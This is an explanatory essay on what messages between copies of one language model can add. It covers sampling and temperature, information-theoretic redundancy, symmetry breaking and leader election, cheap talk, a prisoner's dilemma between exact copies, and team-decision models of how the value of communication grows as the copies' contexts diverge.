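# What messages between copies of one language model can add: from identical contexts to private information and different roles

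## What copies of a language model share and how they can differ

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next word. Assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such networks. A trained network is a file of numbers, so its owner can load it onto many machines and run many copies at once. Developers now build teams in which one copy splits up a task, others work on the parts, and they send each other text as they go. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) open *How to Count AIs*, a law article on who is responsible for the acts of AI agents, with a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They ask whether this is one agent, because the copies start out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own tasks and memory.

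People have things to tell each other largely because they have seen and thought different things. Two runs of one program on the same input have no such differences, so they produce the same text. What a message between copies can add therefore depends on how the copies have come to differ. Understanding how they can differ requires a few facts about how a language model produces text.

### How a model turns a context into text

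Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given a context. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is everything the model has to read at that moment: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, any documents or tool results, any messages from other copies, and the text the model has produced so far. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers inside the network, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. A prompt changes only the context, and whatever the model picks up from it is gone when the conversation ends.

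A language model generates text one token at a time. The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until the model generates a special end marker. In the textbook's example, with a vocabulary cut down to four words, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

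The network gives each possible next token a probability, and the program then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Jurafsky and Martin note that with this method the same model given the same context will generate exactly the same string every time, and that practitioners mostly avoid it because the text is generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, in which the program uses a random number to pick a token according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time.

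A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why engineers call greedy decoding "temperature 0". Small differences in sampling compound because each chosen token joins the context. If two copies draw different words at one step, they compute all their later probabilities from different contexts.

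### When a message between copies is redundant

From here on, a copy means one running instance of a model. Two copies have the same weights but may or may not share anything else. Duplicating only the weights produces an instance with an empty context, while forking a conversation halfway through produces one with the whole history up to that point. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests the limiting case by telling a model that another deployment exists with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asking the model whether that deployment is itself.

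In the limiting case, the two copies have nothing to tell each other. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the context, $r$ for the random numbers that sampling uses and $e$ for the numerical execution, meaning the exact order in which the hardware adds and rounds. The output is then a function of these four things:

$$y = f(\theta, x, r, e)$$

If copies A and B agree in all four respects, they are exact copies, and $y_A = y_B$. B could reproduce anything A might send by running on what it already has. Such a message is redundant, meaning that it does not change what B can infer about the question at hand. Under greedy decoding, the output does not depend on $r$, so agreement in the other three respects is enough. Same-context copies have the same weights and context, but their outputs may still differ because the program samples them.

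The condition on execution matters in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the number of requests a server handles together can change the rounding, and therefore the text, even at temperature 0. The phrase "can infer" is also an idealisation, because it covers everything B could work out from what it has, however long that would take. The redundancy claim is only about information, so a message that adds none can still save its reader a great deal of work.

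### Five ways for copies to come apart

Copies can differ in any of the following, alone or together:

- Random draws: two copies with the same bug report sample different first guesses, and one starts in the parser while the other starts in the database code.
- Reasoning already done: one copy has spent an hour on a proof and has a useful lemma in its context, while the other has only just loaded the problem.
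- Private information: one copy has opened a log file that the other has not seen and cannot reconstruct.
- Role label: two copies read the same instructions, except that one prompt ends "you are worker 1" and the other "you are worker 2".
- Assigned aim: one copy has instructions to buy a car as cheaply as possible, and the other has instructions to sell it for as much as possible.

Apart from the random draws, all of these are differences in context. They need separate names because they make messages useful for different reasons. Take the lemma. If the first copy decoded greedily, the second could generate the same lemma from the same problem, so a message containing it saves an hour and conveys nothing that was out of reach. No amount of computing will recover the log file. (Sampled reasoning is a mixed case, because the lemma then also depends on draws that the second copy never saw.)

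A role label can greatly change how copies behave, even though it adds almost no information about the task. In *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026), a system for answering questions about images, one model first writes a plan, which may, for instance, divide the picture into four quadrants. Four workers with the same weights then receive the same image, question and plan, and only their worker numbers differ. The numbers are there to make the workers specialise instead of all behaving the same way. Communication can undo a useful difference like this as well as exploit one. The system had to stop the workers from reading each other's text while they reasoned, because otherwise they copied each other's reasoning.

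Role labels and assigned aims are easy to confuse. Telling a copy "You are worker 2" labels it but leaves both copies with the same aim. An instruction such as "You are the critic; find fault with whatever worker 1 proposes" probably gives the copy a different aim, so it may have reason to write things that do not serve its partner. Labels can also go unnoticed. If the messaging software prints "from worker 2" above a message, the contexts of two previously identical copies differ from that line on.

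### Measuring what a message adds

The units come from information theory and can be explained with one fair coin. Suppose someone flips the coin and writes the result into A's context but not into B's. The question, $Y$, is which side came up.

Entropy measures how uncertain a reader is about a question. For a fair coin it is one bit, the amount that a single yes-or-no answer settles when both answers are equally likely. With B's context written as $C$, B's uncertainty is $H(Y \mid C) = 1$ bit. Now A sends a true message $M$, "heads", and B's uncertainty falls to zero. The average size of such a fall, taken over the messages that A might have sent, is the conditional mutual information between the question and the message:

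$$I(Y; M \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, M)$$

Here it is one bit. The word "conditional" matters for copies because if B's context had already contained the result, B's entropy would have been zero before the message, and the same message would have added nothing.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a message was to its reader. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reader gave the message before reading it. The message "heads" has a surprisal of one bit if B gave it a probability of one half, and zero if B was certain of it. High surprisal does not make a message useful. "Heads" can have a surprisal of one bit and still remove no uncertainty about whether it will rain tomorrow. Sampled text has a lot of this uninformative surprisal, because a copy could nearly always have worded things differently.

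A language model can easily compute the surprisal of an incoming message, because its own network assigns a probability to each token. But these raw probabilities don't account for the sender's decoding rule, so they can make a completely redundant message from a copy look informative. In the textbook's example, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, which is a surprisal of about 1.2 bits. If the sender is an exact copy that decodes greedily, it was certain to write "all", and a reader that took the decoding rule into account would assign the token a surprisal of zero.

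### What a message can be about

A message can be about the world, the sender's random draw or the sender's intended action. It may give the receiver no new information about one of these but useful information about another.

Even an accurate message about the world can carry no useful information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking whether a customer received the right type of connector. One agent can see which type the customer ordered, and the other can see which type arrived. There are two types, each equally likely to have been ordered and equally likely to have arrived. If the first agent reports the type ordered, the second can work out whether they match, so the message is worth one bit. If the first agent instead reports its honest estimate of the chance of a match, the report is accurate and on topic but worth zero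 bits, because the estimate is 50 per cent whichever type the customer ordered.

A message about a random draw can be useful even if it contains no information about the world. Suppose two copies with the same context face ten files, each equally likely to contain a bug, and each copy has time to check only one. One copy picks a file at random and writes "I drew file 7". This doesn't change the probability that the bug is in file 7, but the other copy can now pick a different file and avoid duplicating the work. Getting agents in the same position to take different actions is called symmetry breaking.

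In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) mention a purer case, in which the messages describe nothing and serve only as a joint coin toss. Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together but disagree on whether to see an opera or a prize fight. Each says "odd" or "even", and they go to one event if the words match and the other if they differ. This method requires draws that vary independently. Exact copies would say the same word every time, so they would always go to the same event.

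Announcing an intended action also helps, even though it gives no one information about the world. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto leave a car park in separate cars, hoping to eat together at one of three equally good restaurants. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", Roberto learns nothing about the food, but he knows where to meet her.

An announced action can also hide what the sender has seen. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) gives a small example with two hidden bits, of which Alice sees the first and Bob the second. One action is right unless both bits are 0, which is the least likely combination. Suppose that combination has probability 0.1 and the other three have 0.3 each. If Alice sees a 1, the action is certainly right, and if she sees a 0, it is right with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. It is her best choice either way, so Bob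 learns nothing about her bit from hearing it. If she instead reports the probability that the action is right, he can infer her bit and combine it with his own to find the right action every time. In the connector case, by contrast, the probability was the uninformative report. A message is informative only if the sender would have sent a different one after seeing something different.

### Cheap talk

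Most of what copies write to each other is what economists call cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect the listener's beliefs. A binding commitment, such as an enforceable contract, also restricts what the speaker can do afterwards or penalizes the speaker for breaking it. The definition fits copies only roughly, because messages use computation and space in the reader's context, and the reader can verify a claim about a file it can open.

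Cheap talk can still carry information, because listeners act on it and the speaker may care what they do. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who wants to give her the job that suits it. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, the employer can believe her, since a lie would hurt her too. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, so the claim conveys nothing. Two copies with the same assigned aim are like Sally in the first case. Neither gains by misleading the other, so the value of a message depends on what information its reader lacks. If their aims differ, the reader also has to consider what the sender would gain from being believed.

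## Proofs that exact copies have nothing to tell each other

If two exact copies write to each other at the same time, every message each one receives will be identical to the one it has just written, however long the exchange lasts. Computer scientists proved this long before language models existed, because networks of identical processors raise the same problem.

### Copies that talk in step stay in step

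Suppose exact copies A and B talk in rounds. In each round both write a message, the software delivers the two messages at the same moment, and each copy's context grows by the message it wrote and the message it received. Call everything that determines a copy's next output its state, and write $s_k$ for a copy's state after $k$ rounds. The message and the next state are then

$$m_k = G(s_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = F(s_k,\ m_k^{\text{sent}},\ m_k^{\text{received}})$$

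The proof is by induction. Before the first round, the two states are equal by assumption. If they are equal after round $k$, both copies compute the same message, so each receives the same message it sent. Each then computes its new state from the same inputs, so the states are equal after round $k+1$. The states are therefore equal after every round, whatever the messages contain. Waiting does not make them differ, because if one copy waits, so does the other.

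Suppose there are two tasks and two exact copies should take one each. Both write "I'll take the first." Both see the clash and write "Fine, I'll take the second," so they clash again. A cleverer rule for settling clashes doesn't help, because both copies apply it to the same history and so make the same choice.

The lecture notes *Leader Election* use the same induction to show that identical deterministic processors cannot elect a leader. An election succeeds if exactly one processor decides that it is the leader and all the others decide that they are not. But if one of these processors decides that it is the leader, all the others decide the same in the same round. The notes prove this for a ring, where each processor exchanges messages only with its neighbours, and extend it to networks where every processor is linked to every other, as in a group chat among copies.

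The result goes back to Dana Angluin's 1980 paper *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, which studied anonymous networks, whose processors have no unique identifiers. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, describes her condition that no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader if the network can be folded onto a smaller one so that every processor's surroundings match those of its counterpart. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* summarises her argument with a ring of four processors in which opposite processors are always in the same state. The same reasoning applies to a team of copies that are only partly alike. If four copies are arranged in a ring with two different contexts alternating, each copy will always be in the same state as the one opposite it.

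The proof applies only if both copies write before either reads. If the software lets A speak first, A writes into an empty conversation and B writes after reading A's message, so their contexts differ. Boldi and colleagues discuss this case for two linked processors, which cannot elect a leader in lockstep but can if a scheduler wakes them one at a time. A rule such as "claim the lead unless someone already has" then works, even though both follow the same rule. Arrival times can also distinguish the copies, because messages from machines whose speeds vary at random practically never arrive at the same instant. So two copies in an ordinary turn-by-turn chat stop being exact copies with the first message. At that point they differ only in who spoke first, which gives neither of them information about the task.

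### A sampled message says nothing about the world

If two copies of a model have the same context, a message from copy A gives copy B no new information about the world. This holds even when the copies sample, so that their messages differ and B often could not have predicted what A would write.

Let $W$ be any fact about the world, say where a bug is, and let $C$ be the shared context. (The weights count as part of $C$ here, and with them everything the model picked up in training.) A computes its message $M$ from $C$ and a random draw, and the random number generator has no connection with the bug. Once $C$ is fixed, then, the chance of each message is the same whatever $W$ is:

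$$P(M \mid C, W) = P(M \mid C)$$

By Bayes' rule, B's probabilities for $W$ should be the same after reading the message as before. The message removes no uncertainty, so

$$I(W; M \mid C) = 0$$

Suppose the context makes it 70 per cent likely that the bug is in the parser and 30 per cent likely that it is in the database code, and A names each place with those probabilities. A writes "It's in the database code." This message has a surprisal of about 1.7 bits for B. But A would have written it 30 per cent of the time wherever the bug was, so B learns only the result of A's random draw and should still think the parser 70 per cent likely. The same argument applies to a long conversation, because the copies compute each later message from $C$, the earlier messages and fresh random draws. It stops applying when one of them opens a file or runs a test, because the result is private information.

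In the language of information theory, $W$, $C$ and $M$ form a Markov chain, which means that the message depends on the world only through the context. The data-processing inequality follows: no processing of the context, random or not, can produce a message with more information about $W$ than the context had. The usual proof, as in the lecture notes *Properties of Information Measures 2*, starts from the information that context and message together give about $W$ and splits it up in two ways, according to which of them comes first:

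$$I(W; C) + I(W; M \mid C) = I(W; M) + I(W; C \mid M)$$

The second term on the left is zero, as just shown, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(W; M) \le I(W; C)$.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to teams of language-model agents and restate it in terms of error rates. Suppose a method answers a question from A's message alone. A reader with the full context can match its error rate without receiving anything, by drawing its own message from the distribution A used and applying the method to that. So if A and B are copies with the same context, B could do as well on average with a message it wrote itself as with the one it got from A.

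A sampled message can still be right by luck. If $W$ is a password that neither copy has seen, A may happen to guess it. B cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one without trying the password, and then the information comes from the trial. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) contains a version of the inequality for individual strings, in which randomised computation can increase information only with negligible probability.

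### What the draw is good for

In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his columns for *Scientific American*, Hofstadter (1985) imagines that you and your friend Jane have nearly identical taste in music, and that two concerts fall on the same evening. You are going to the better one, and you would love Jane's report on the other because she hears everything as you do. But for the same reason, she will go to the same concert as you. The more similar your tastes are, the more useful her report would be, but the less likely she is to be able to give it.

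Random draws can send such friends, or copies, to different places. Go back to the two copies that must take different tasks, and suppose they sample but stay silent. Having the same context, they have the same probability $p$ of picking task 1, and they pick independently. They end up with different tasks with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the best value of $p$ is one half. No prompt or temperature improves on that as long as both copies get the same one. (Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general bound for any number of agents and targets.)

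Now suppose each copy first draws a random $k$-bit number and sends it to the other, under the rule that the copy with the lower number takes task 1. They fail only if the numbers are equal, which happens with probability $2^{-k}$. With one bit they fail half the time, which is no better than sending no messages. With ten bits they fail less than once in a thousand attempts, and with twenty about once in a million. Each number has a surprisal of $k$ bits and contains no information about the tasks, but B can learn A's draw only from A's message. The rule is a convention, and giving task 1 to the copy with the higher number would work equally well. The shared prompt should state the rule, because copies that choose their own might sample opposite ones.

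The numbers also have to be properly random. Two copies tie with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the chance that a copy writes number $i$. If a model writes one number a third of the time, two copies tie with probability at least 1/9, however many digits they are allowed. Calling an ordinary random number generator avoids the problem, provided the copies use different seeds.

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma shows what a larger group loses by staying silent. Twenty leading rational thinkers each get a letter from an oil trillionaire, who offers a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram within 48 hours, on condition that exactly one of them replies. They may not contact each other. If all twenty reason their way to the same action, either twenty telegrams arrive or none does, and nobody wins. The best they can do is to roll dice. If each replies with probability $p$, the chance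 of exactly one reply is

$$20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}$$

which is highest at $p = 1/20$, where it is $0.95^{19}$, or about 0.38. For ever larger groups the best achievable chance falls towards $1/e$, just under 0.37. Many people object that a player whose die comes up wrong has nothing to lose by replying anyway. Hofstadter answers that such a player never really decided to abide by the die, and among identical reasoners the other nineteen would be cheating too.

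One round of messages would nearly solve the problem. If each player could send the others a random 20-bit number and only the player with the lowest number sent a telegram, the chance of a tie among any of the 190 pairs would be below 0.02 per cent. The other players would have no reason to break the rule, because a second telegram cancels the prize. Boldi and colleagues note that, in general, the number of random bits each processor needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the network.

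Itai and Rodeh's method for electing a leader in a ring amounts to playing Platonia repeatedly, with messages between rounds. Each of the $a$ remaining processors volunteers with probability $1/a$, and every volunteer sends a signal round the ring so that all the processors can count the volunteers. A single volunteer becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain, and if there are none, the same processors try again. As the ring grows, the average number of rounds approaches 2.44. It would approach $e$, or about 2.72, if every failed round were followed by a fresh start with all the processors.

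The processors must know how many of them there are. The *Leader Election* notes give the example of a ring of unknown size, which might have three members or six. In a ring of six, each processor may happen to draw the same random bits as the one opposite it, and then every processor sees exactly what it would see in a ring of three.

### Readers that have not worked everything out

The claim that same-context copies have nothing to tell each other about the world faces an obvious objection. Suppose the shared context contains a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, and A sends B the primes. The context already determines them, so $I(W; M \mid C)$ is zero. But B had no feasible way to find the primes and can check them with a single multiplication, so it seems wrong to call the message redundant.

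The objection is only to the premise that the reader knows everything its context implies. The entropy $H(W \mid C)$ describes a reader that has computed the exact probability of $W$ given $C$, which a real copy usually hasn't done. The message still depends only on the context and a random draw, and the data-processing inequality is still true of the quantities it relates. But zero conditional mutual information no longer implies that the message is useless to such a copy.

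*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces mutual information with a measure better suited to readers with limited computation. A message counts as informative if it improves the best prediction that some restricted set of methods can make. Without the restriction, the measure reduces to ordinary mutual information. With it, computation can create usable information, for instance by decrypting an intercepted message, and the data-processing inequality no longer holds. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds the example of a cryptographic random number generator, which deterministically turns a short seed into a long string. To an observer with limited time, the string contains far more information than the seed did. A copy that has the seed can run the generator itself with little computation, so it gains little from being sent the string. A copy that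 has only the string would gain much more from being sent the seed, because recovering the seed from the string is hard.

None of this affects the induction proof, which shows that two machines stay in the same state however fast or slow they are. If A finds the primes after an hour, its exact copy finds them in the same step. A useful lemma is worth sending only between copies whose states already differ, because one started earlier or because its random draws led it to a better line of reasoning.

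A message can also change what a copy writes next without giving it any new information, by joining its context. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its formal model of agent teams, where an incoming token replaces the one the agent would have generated. Exact copies can influence each other in this way, and a copy may well respond differently to an argument that comes back as somebody else's than to one it remembers writing. But a developer could get the same effect with only one copy, by feeding its own last message back to it as a message received.

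Partners can save time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a single agent can do the work of any team in their model with the same total computation, up to a constant factor, but the team may finish sooner. For example, to find out whether a list of 1,024 zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, a single agent needs a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. If 1,024 agents hold one digit each, they can combine their results in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. These savings always require messages. If a fixed amount of communication is enough for a task however long the input gets, a single agent can also do it in a fixed number of steps.

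Tran and Kiela, who also tested single agents against teams, point out that language models differ from ideal readers in another way, by using long or noisy contexts imperfectly. The data-processing inequality compares a message with the full context, not with the part that the reader manages to use. If B has a 300-page file in its context and has missed the one line that matters, A can help by quoting that line.

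A copy can also learn from votes. Sampling one answer doesn't tell it how likely it was to give that answer. In the bug example, B might have written "database code" when it had only a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If it then sees that seven of ten other copies wrote "parser", it has a fair estimate of the model's probabilities and would do well to switch. An ideal reader would have computed the 70 per cent from the start and learned nothing from the votes. I think it is most useful to see agreement among same-context copies as evidence about what the model tends to say. It is evidence about the world only to the extent that the reader hasn't yet worked out what its own context supports.

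### Promises between exact copies

Identical instructions can give two copies conflicting goals. If both are told "Earn as much as you can for yourself", "yourself" refers to a different copy in each context. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Hofstadter's version, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

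Hofstadter argues that perfectly rational players would cooperate. If reasoning alone determines the choice, everyone makes the same one, so either all cooperate or all defect, and everyone prefers the first. He calls players superrational if they take this into account and rely on the others to do so too. If both players cooperate with probability $p$, each can expect $1 + 3p - p^2$ dollars, which is highest when $p$ is 1, so choosing at random doesn't help. When he put a version of the game to twenty of his friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated. People, even clever ones, are evidently not alike enough for the argument to apply directly. Exact copies are alike enough, because the induction proof guarantees that they make the same choice even if they reason badly.

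Suppose such copies can exchange one message before they choose. A writes "I will cooperate" and receives the same message from B. A could have predicted B's message with certainty from its own, so the message has a surprisal of zero. A already had conclusive reason to expect B to make the same choice as A, and the promise gives it no further reason. The promise also doesn't show which choice they will both make, because if A is going to break its promise, B will too.

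Whether A should cooperate is a separate and famously disputed question. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, ties it to a puzzle in which you may take a thousand dollars that you can see, and you also get a million if and only if a predictor foresaw that you would leave the thousand. The predictor could work by putting a replica of you in the same position and watching what it does, and Lewis argues that your partner in a prisoner's dilemma is such a replica.

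Evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best news. If A cooperates, that is conclusive evidence that B does too, and A gets $3. If A defects, so does B, and A gets $1. So A should cooperate, whether or not there was a promise. The partners needn't be exact copies. Cooperating is still the better news if they choose alike more than 50.05 per cent of the time with Lewis's sums of money, or more than five times in seven with Hofstadter's smaller stakes.

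Causal decision theorists judge an act only by its effects. A's choice has no effect on B's, and A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates ($5 instead of $3) or defects ($1 instead of nothing), so they conclude that A should defect. Lewis takes this side "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". The philosopher Leslie (1991) finds that hard to accept. He argues that someone with an exact double can ensure that the double does something simply by doing it themselves. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is just as good as true causation for getting things done.

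The two schools agree that the promise adds nothing. Evidential theorists consider it superfluous because the copies' similarity already justifies cooperating, while causal theorists consider it cheap talk because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. A copy that reasoned causally might still send the promise in the hope of swaying its partner, and then defect, but it would know that its partner was doing the same.

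The exchange can be informative if A is unsure whether its partner is an exact copy. Receiving a long message that matches its own word for word is strong evidence that the partner is a copy, which may be enough to make an evidential reasoner cooperate. Because the evidence comes from the match, identical messages of the same length on any other subject would work as well as identical promises.

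## How the value of a message grows as contexts diverge

Once one copy opens a file that the other has not seen, it can tell the other something new about the world in a message. This often happens when copies work separately. Two forks of one conversation start with the same context, and every document or test result that only one of them reads makes their contexts less alike. In a simple, exactly solvable model, the value of messages rises at first as the contexts diverge, but it can peak before the contexts become unrelated.

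### When private information is worth sending

Economists use the word team for a group whose members share one goal but control different actions and have different information. For a team of copies, the value of communication is the best expected payoff with messages minus the best expected payoff without them:

$$V = \max_{\text{messages, actions}} \mathbb{E}[u] \;-\; \max_{\text{actions only}} \mathbb{E}[u]$$

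Both terms assume that the copies act as well as they can, so $V$ excludes improvements that the copies could have made without messages. $V$ cannot be negative, because an ideal reader can always ignore what it receives, though this guarantee does not hold when aims conflict. If sending messages carries a penalty, the team should subtract it from $V$. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, subtract such a penalty in a formal model where agents choose at every step which private information to share and then how to act. They show that finding the best plan is computationally intractable in general.

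Private information is worth nothing if it could not change what anyone does. Suppose copy B can search only one place for a bug, and finding it is worth 1. As in the earlier example, the parser is 70 per cent likely to contain the bug and the database code 30 per cent, so B searches the parser and expects 0.7. Copy A has read a log. If the log could only move the parser's probability to 60 or 80 per cent, B would search the parser whatever A wrote, so A's message would be worth nothing even though it would remove about 0.035 bits of uncertainty on average. Now suppose the log lowers the parser's probability to 40 per cent one time in four and raises it to 80 per cent otherwise. When the probability falls to 40 per cent, B switches to the database code and has a 60 per cent chance of finding the bug instead of 40. That gain of 0.2 occurs a quarter of the time, so the message is worth 0.05.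 If the log always showed where the bug was, the message would be worth 0.3.

The economists Radner and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that a small amount of information typically has no marginal value. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, they found this result in a seemingly general model. Unless larger amounts of the information are also useless, its returns must then increase over some range. They also gave examples that violate the model's assumptions, in which returns diminish from the start.

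### A team of two

The standard model of a team whose members have different information has a quadratic payoff and normally distributed signals. *Communication and Influence* credits it to Marschak and Radner's 1972 book on teams, which built on theorems Radner published in 1962.

Imagine two copies writing the two halves of a software manual, each having read the code for its own half. Let $x_1$ be how much more detail than usual the first half needs (negative if it needs less), and let $a_1$ be how much more detail than usual the first copy writes. Define $x_2$ and $a_2$ in the same way for the second half. Both copies want to maximise

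$$u = 2(x_1a_1 + x_2a_2) - a_1^2 - a_2^2 - 2q\,a_1a_2$$

If $q$ is zero, the halves are independent tasks and each copy does best by setting its action equal to its signal. Departing from the usual level in the same direction raises the copies' payoff if $q$ is negative, as when readers want the halves to match, and lowers it if $q$ is positive, as when the manual has a page limit. The absolute value of $q$ is below 1, so the payoff has a single peak.

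Each signal has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. The signals are identical when $r = 1$ and provide no information about each other when $r = 0$.

With full communication, both copies know both signals. Setting the derivatives of the payoff to zero gives $x_1 = a_1 + q a_2$ and $x_2 = a_2 + q a_1$, so

$$a_1 = \frac{x_1 - q x_2}{1-q^2}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{x_2 - q x_1}{1-q^2}$$

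Putting these back into the payoff gives $(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2q x_1x_2)/(1-q^2)$. The squares average 1 and the product averages $r$, so the expected payoff is

$$\frac{2(1-qr)}{1-q^2}$$

Without messages, the first copy has to guess what the second will do. Its best estimate of $x_2$ is $r x_1$. If the second copy multiplies its signal by some number $b$, the first should choose $a_1 = x_1 - q b r x_1$. For both copies to be using the same $b$, it must satisfy $b = 1 - qbr$, which gives

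$$b = \frac{1}{1+qr}$$

The expected payoff is then $4b - 2b^2(1+qr) = 2b$, or $2/(1+qr)$. So far this shows only that neither copy can improve the silent rule by changing its own behavior alone. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) restates the theorems of Radner that complete the argument. When the payoff has this form and the signals are jointly normal, a pair of rules that are best replies to each other is the best possible pair, and it is linear in the signals.

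Subtracting the silent payoff from the full one leaves $(1-qr)(1+qr) - (1-q^2)$ in the numerator, which simplifies to $q^2(1-r^2)$. The value of full communication is therefore

$$V = \frac{2q^2(1-r^2)}{(1-q^2)(1+qr)}$$

For $q = -0.5$, where the copies want to match, the formulas give:

| Correlation $r$ | Payoff in silence | Payoff with full communication | Gain | Gain as a share of the silent payoff |
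|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 3.64 | 3.87 | 0.23 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 2.29 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 31% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 33% |

The gain is zero at $r = 1$ because each copy can infer its partner's signal from its own. It is also zero when $q = 0$, however different the signals are, because neither copy's best action then depends on what the other knows. For example, two copies working on unrelated bugs may have no reason to exchange messages, even if each knows a lot that the other doesn't.

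The gain dips at the bottom of the table because lowering $r$ has two opposing effects. Each copy can predict less of its partner's signal, and the unpredictable part has variance $1-r^2$. But each copy also responds less strongly to its own signal, with $b$ falling from 2 at $r = 1$ to 1 at $r = 0$, because a large departure from the usual level leads to a worse result if its partner doesn't match it. Between $r = 0.25$ and $r = 0$, the unpredictable variance grows by only 7 per cent while $b$ shrinks by 12.5 per cent, so the gain falls. The peak is at about $r = 0.27$. With $q = +0.5$, the copies respond more strongly as $r$ falls, and the gain rises steadily from $r = 1$ to $r = 0$.

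As a fraction of the silent payoff, the gain equals $q^2(1-r^2)/(1-q^2)$, which always grows as the signals become less alike. With $q = -0.5$, though, the team does worse as $r$ falls, even with full communication. Messages become more important in that case because the copies do worse without them than they did when their signals were more alike.

A single message provides much of the gain. If the first copy sends $x_1$ and gets no reply, the second can respond to both signals, and the first can allow for this when choosing its action. The expected payoff is then $1 + (1-qr)^2/(1-q^2)$. With $q = -0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, the message raises the expected payoff by 0.42, and a reply containing $x_2$ adds the remaining 0.25.

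### What copies can do without messages

To follow the best silent rule, a copy has to predict how its partner will respond to a signal that the copy itself cannot see. Shared weights help because two copies with the same description of the task will probably arrive at the same rule. Each can then estimate the other's action from what it would do itself with a different signal.

Suppose instead that two strangers ignore the link between their tasks and each set their action equal to their signal. With $q = -0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, they get 2.5, while the best silent rule gives 2.67. Full communication would add 0.83 for them but only 0.67 for copies that had found the best silent rule. So being alike can make messages less valuable even when the copies' private information is as different as the strangers'.

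Copies with shared weights are likely to use the same rule, but that rule may be a bad one. Outside the normal-quadratic case, good rules can be very hard to find. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Such problems may also have several good pairs of rules, where a rule from one pair works badly with a rule from another. Two copies that pick the same pair avoid this mismatch, provided the rules don't require them to act differently in identical positions.

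A developer can also choose how alike to make the contexts. Ui discusses a result of Crémer's that compares giving both members of a team the same noisy report about an uncertain quantity with giving them separate reports that are equally noisy but have independent errors. The same report is better when the members gain from matching each other, and separate reports are better when one member's action makes the other's less useful. By this reasoning, two copies that have to write compatible pieces of code should read the same imperfect specification, while two copies drawing on one budget should read different estimates of how much they need.

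The value of a message also depends on team size. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, consider an organisation in which one manager allocates resources among many processes, each run by a local manager. When the team is large and the allocations already use full information, giving every local manager full information too adds almost nothing. Similarly, if a coordinating copy has read all the workers' reports, the workers may gain little from reading one another's.

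### How many bits the reader needs

A sender can use far fewer bits if its reader already has related information, even if the sender hasn't seen exactly what the reader has. Suppose copy A's context includes the fact that a test fails at line 4,217 of a 10,000-line file. Copy B's context has an older version, in which the same test fails at line 4,214, and both contexts include the fact that edits have moved the line by at most four places. A can send just the digit 7, without seeing B's version, and B can recover 4,217 by choosing the number ending in 7 that is closest to 4,214. The digit takes about 3.3 bits, compared with about 13.3 for the full line number.

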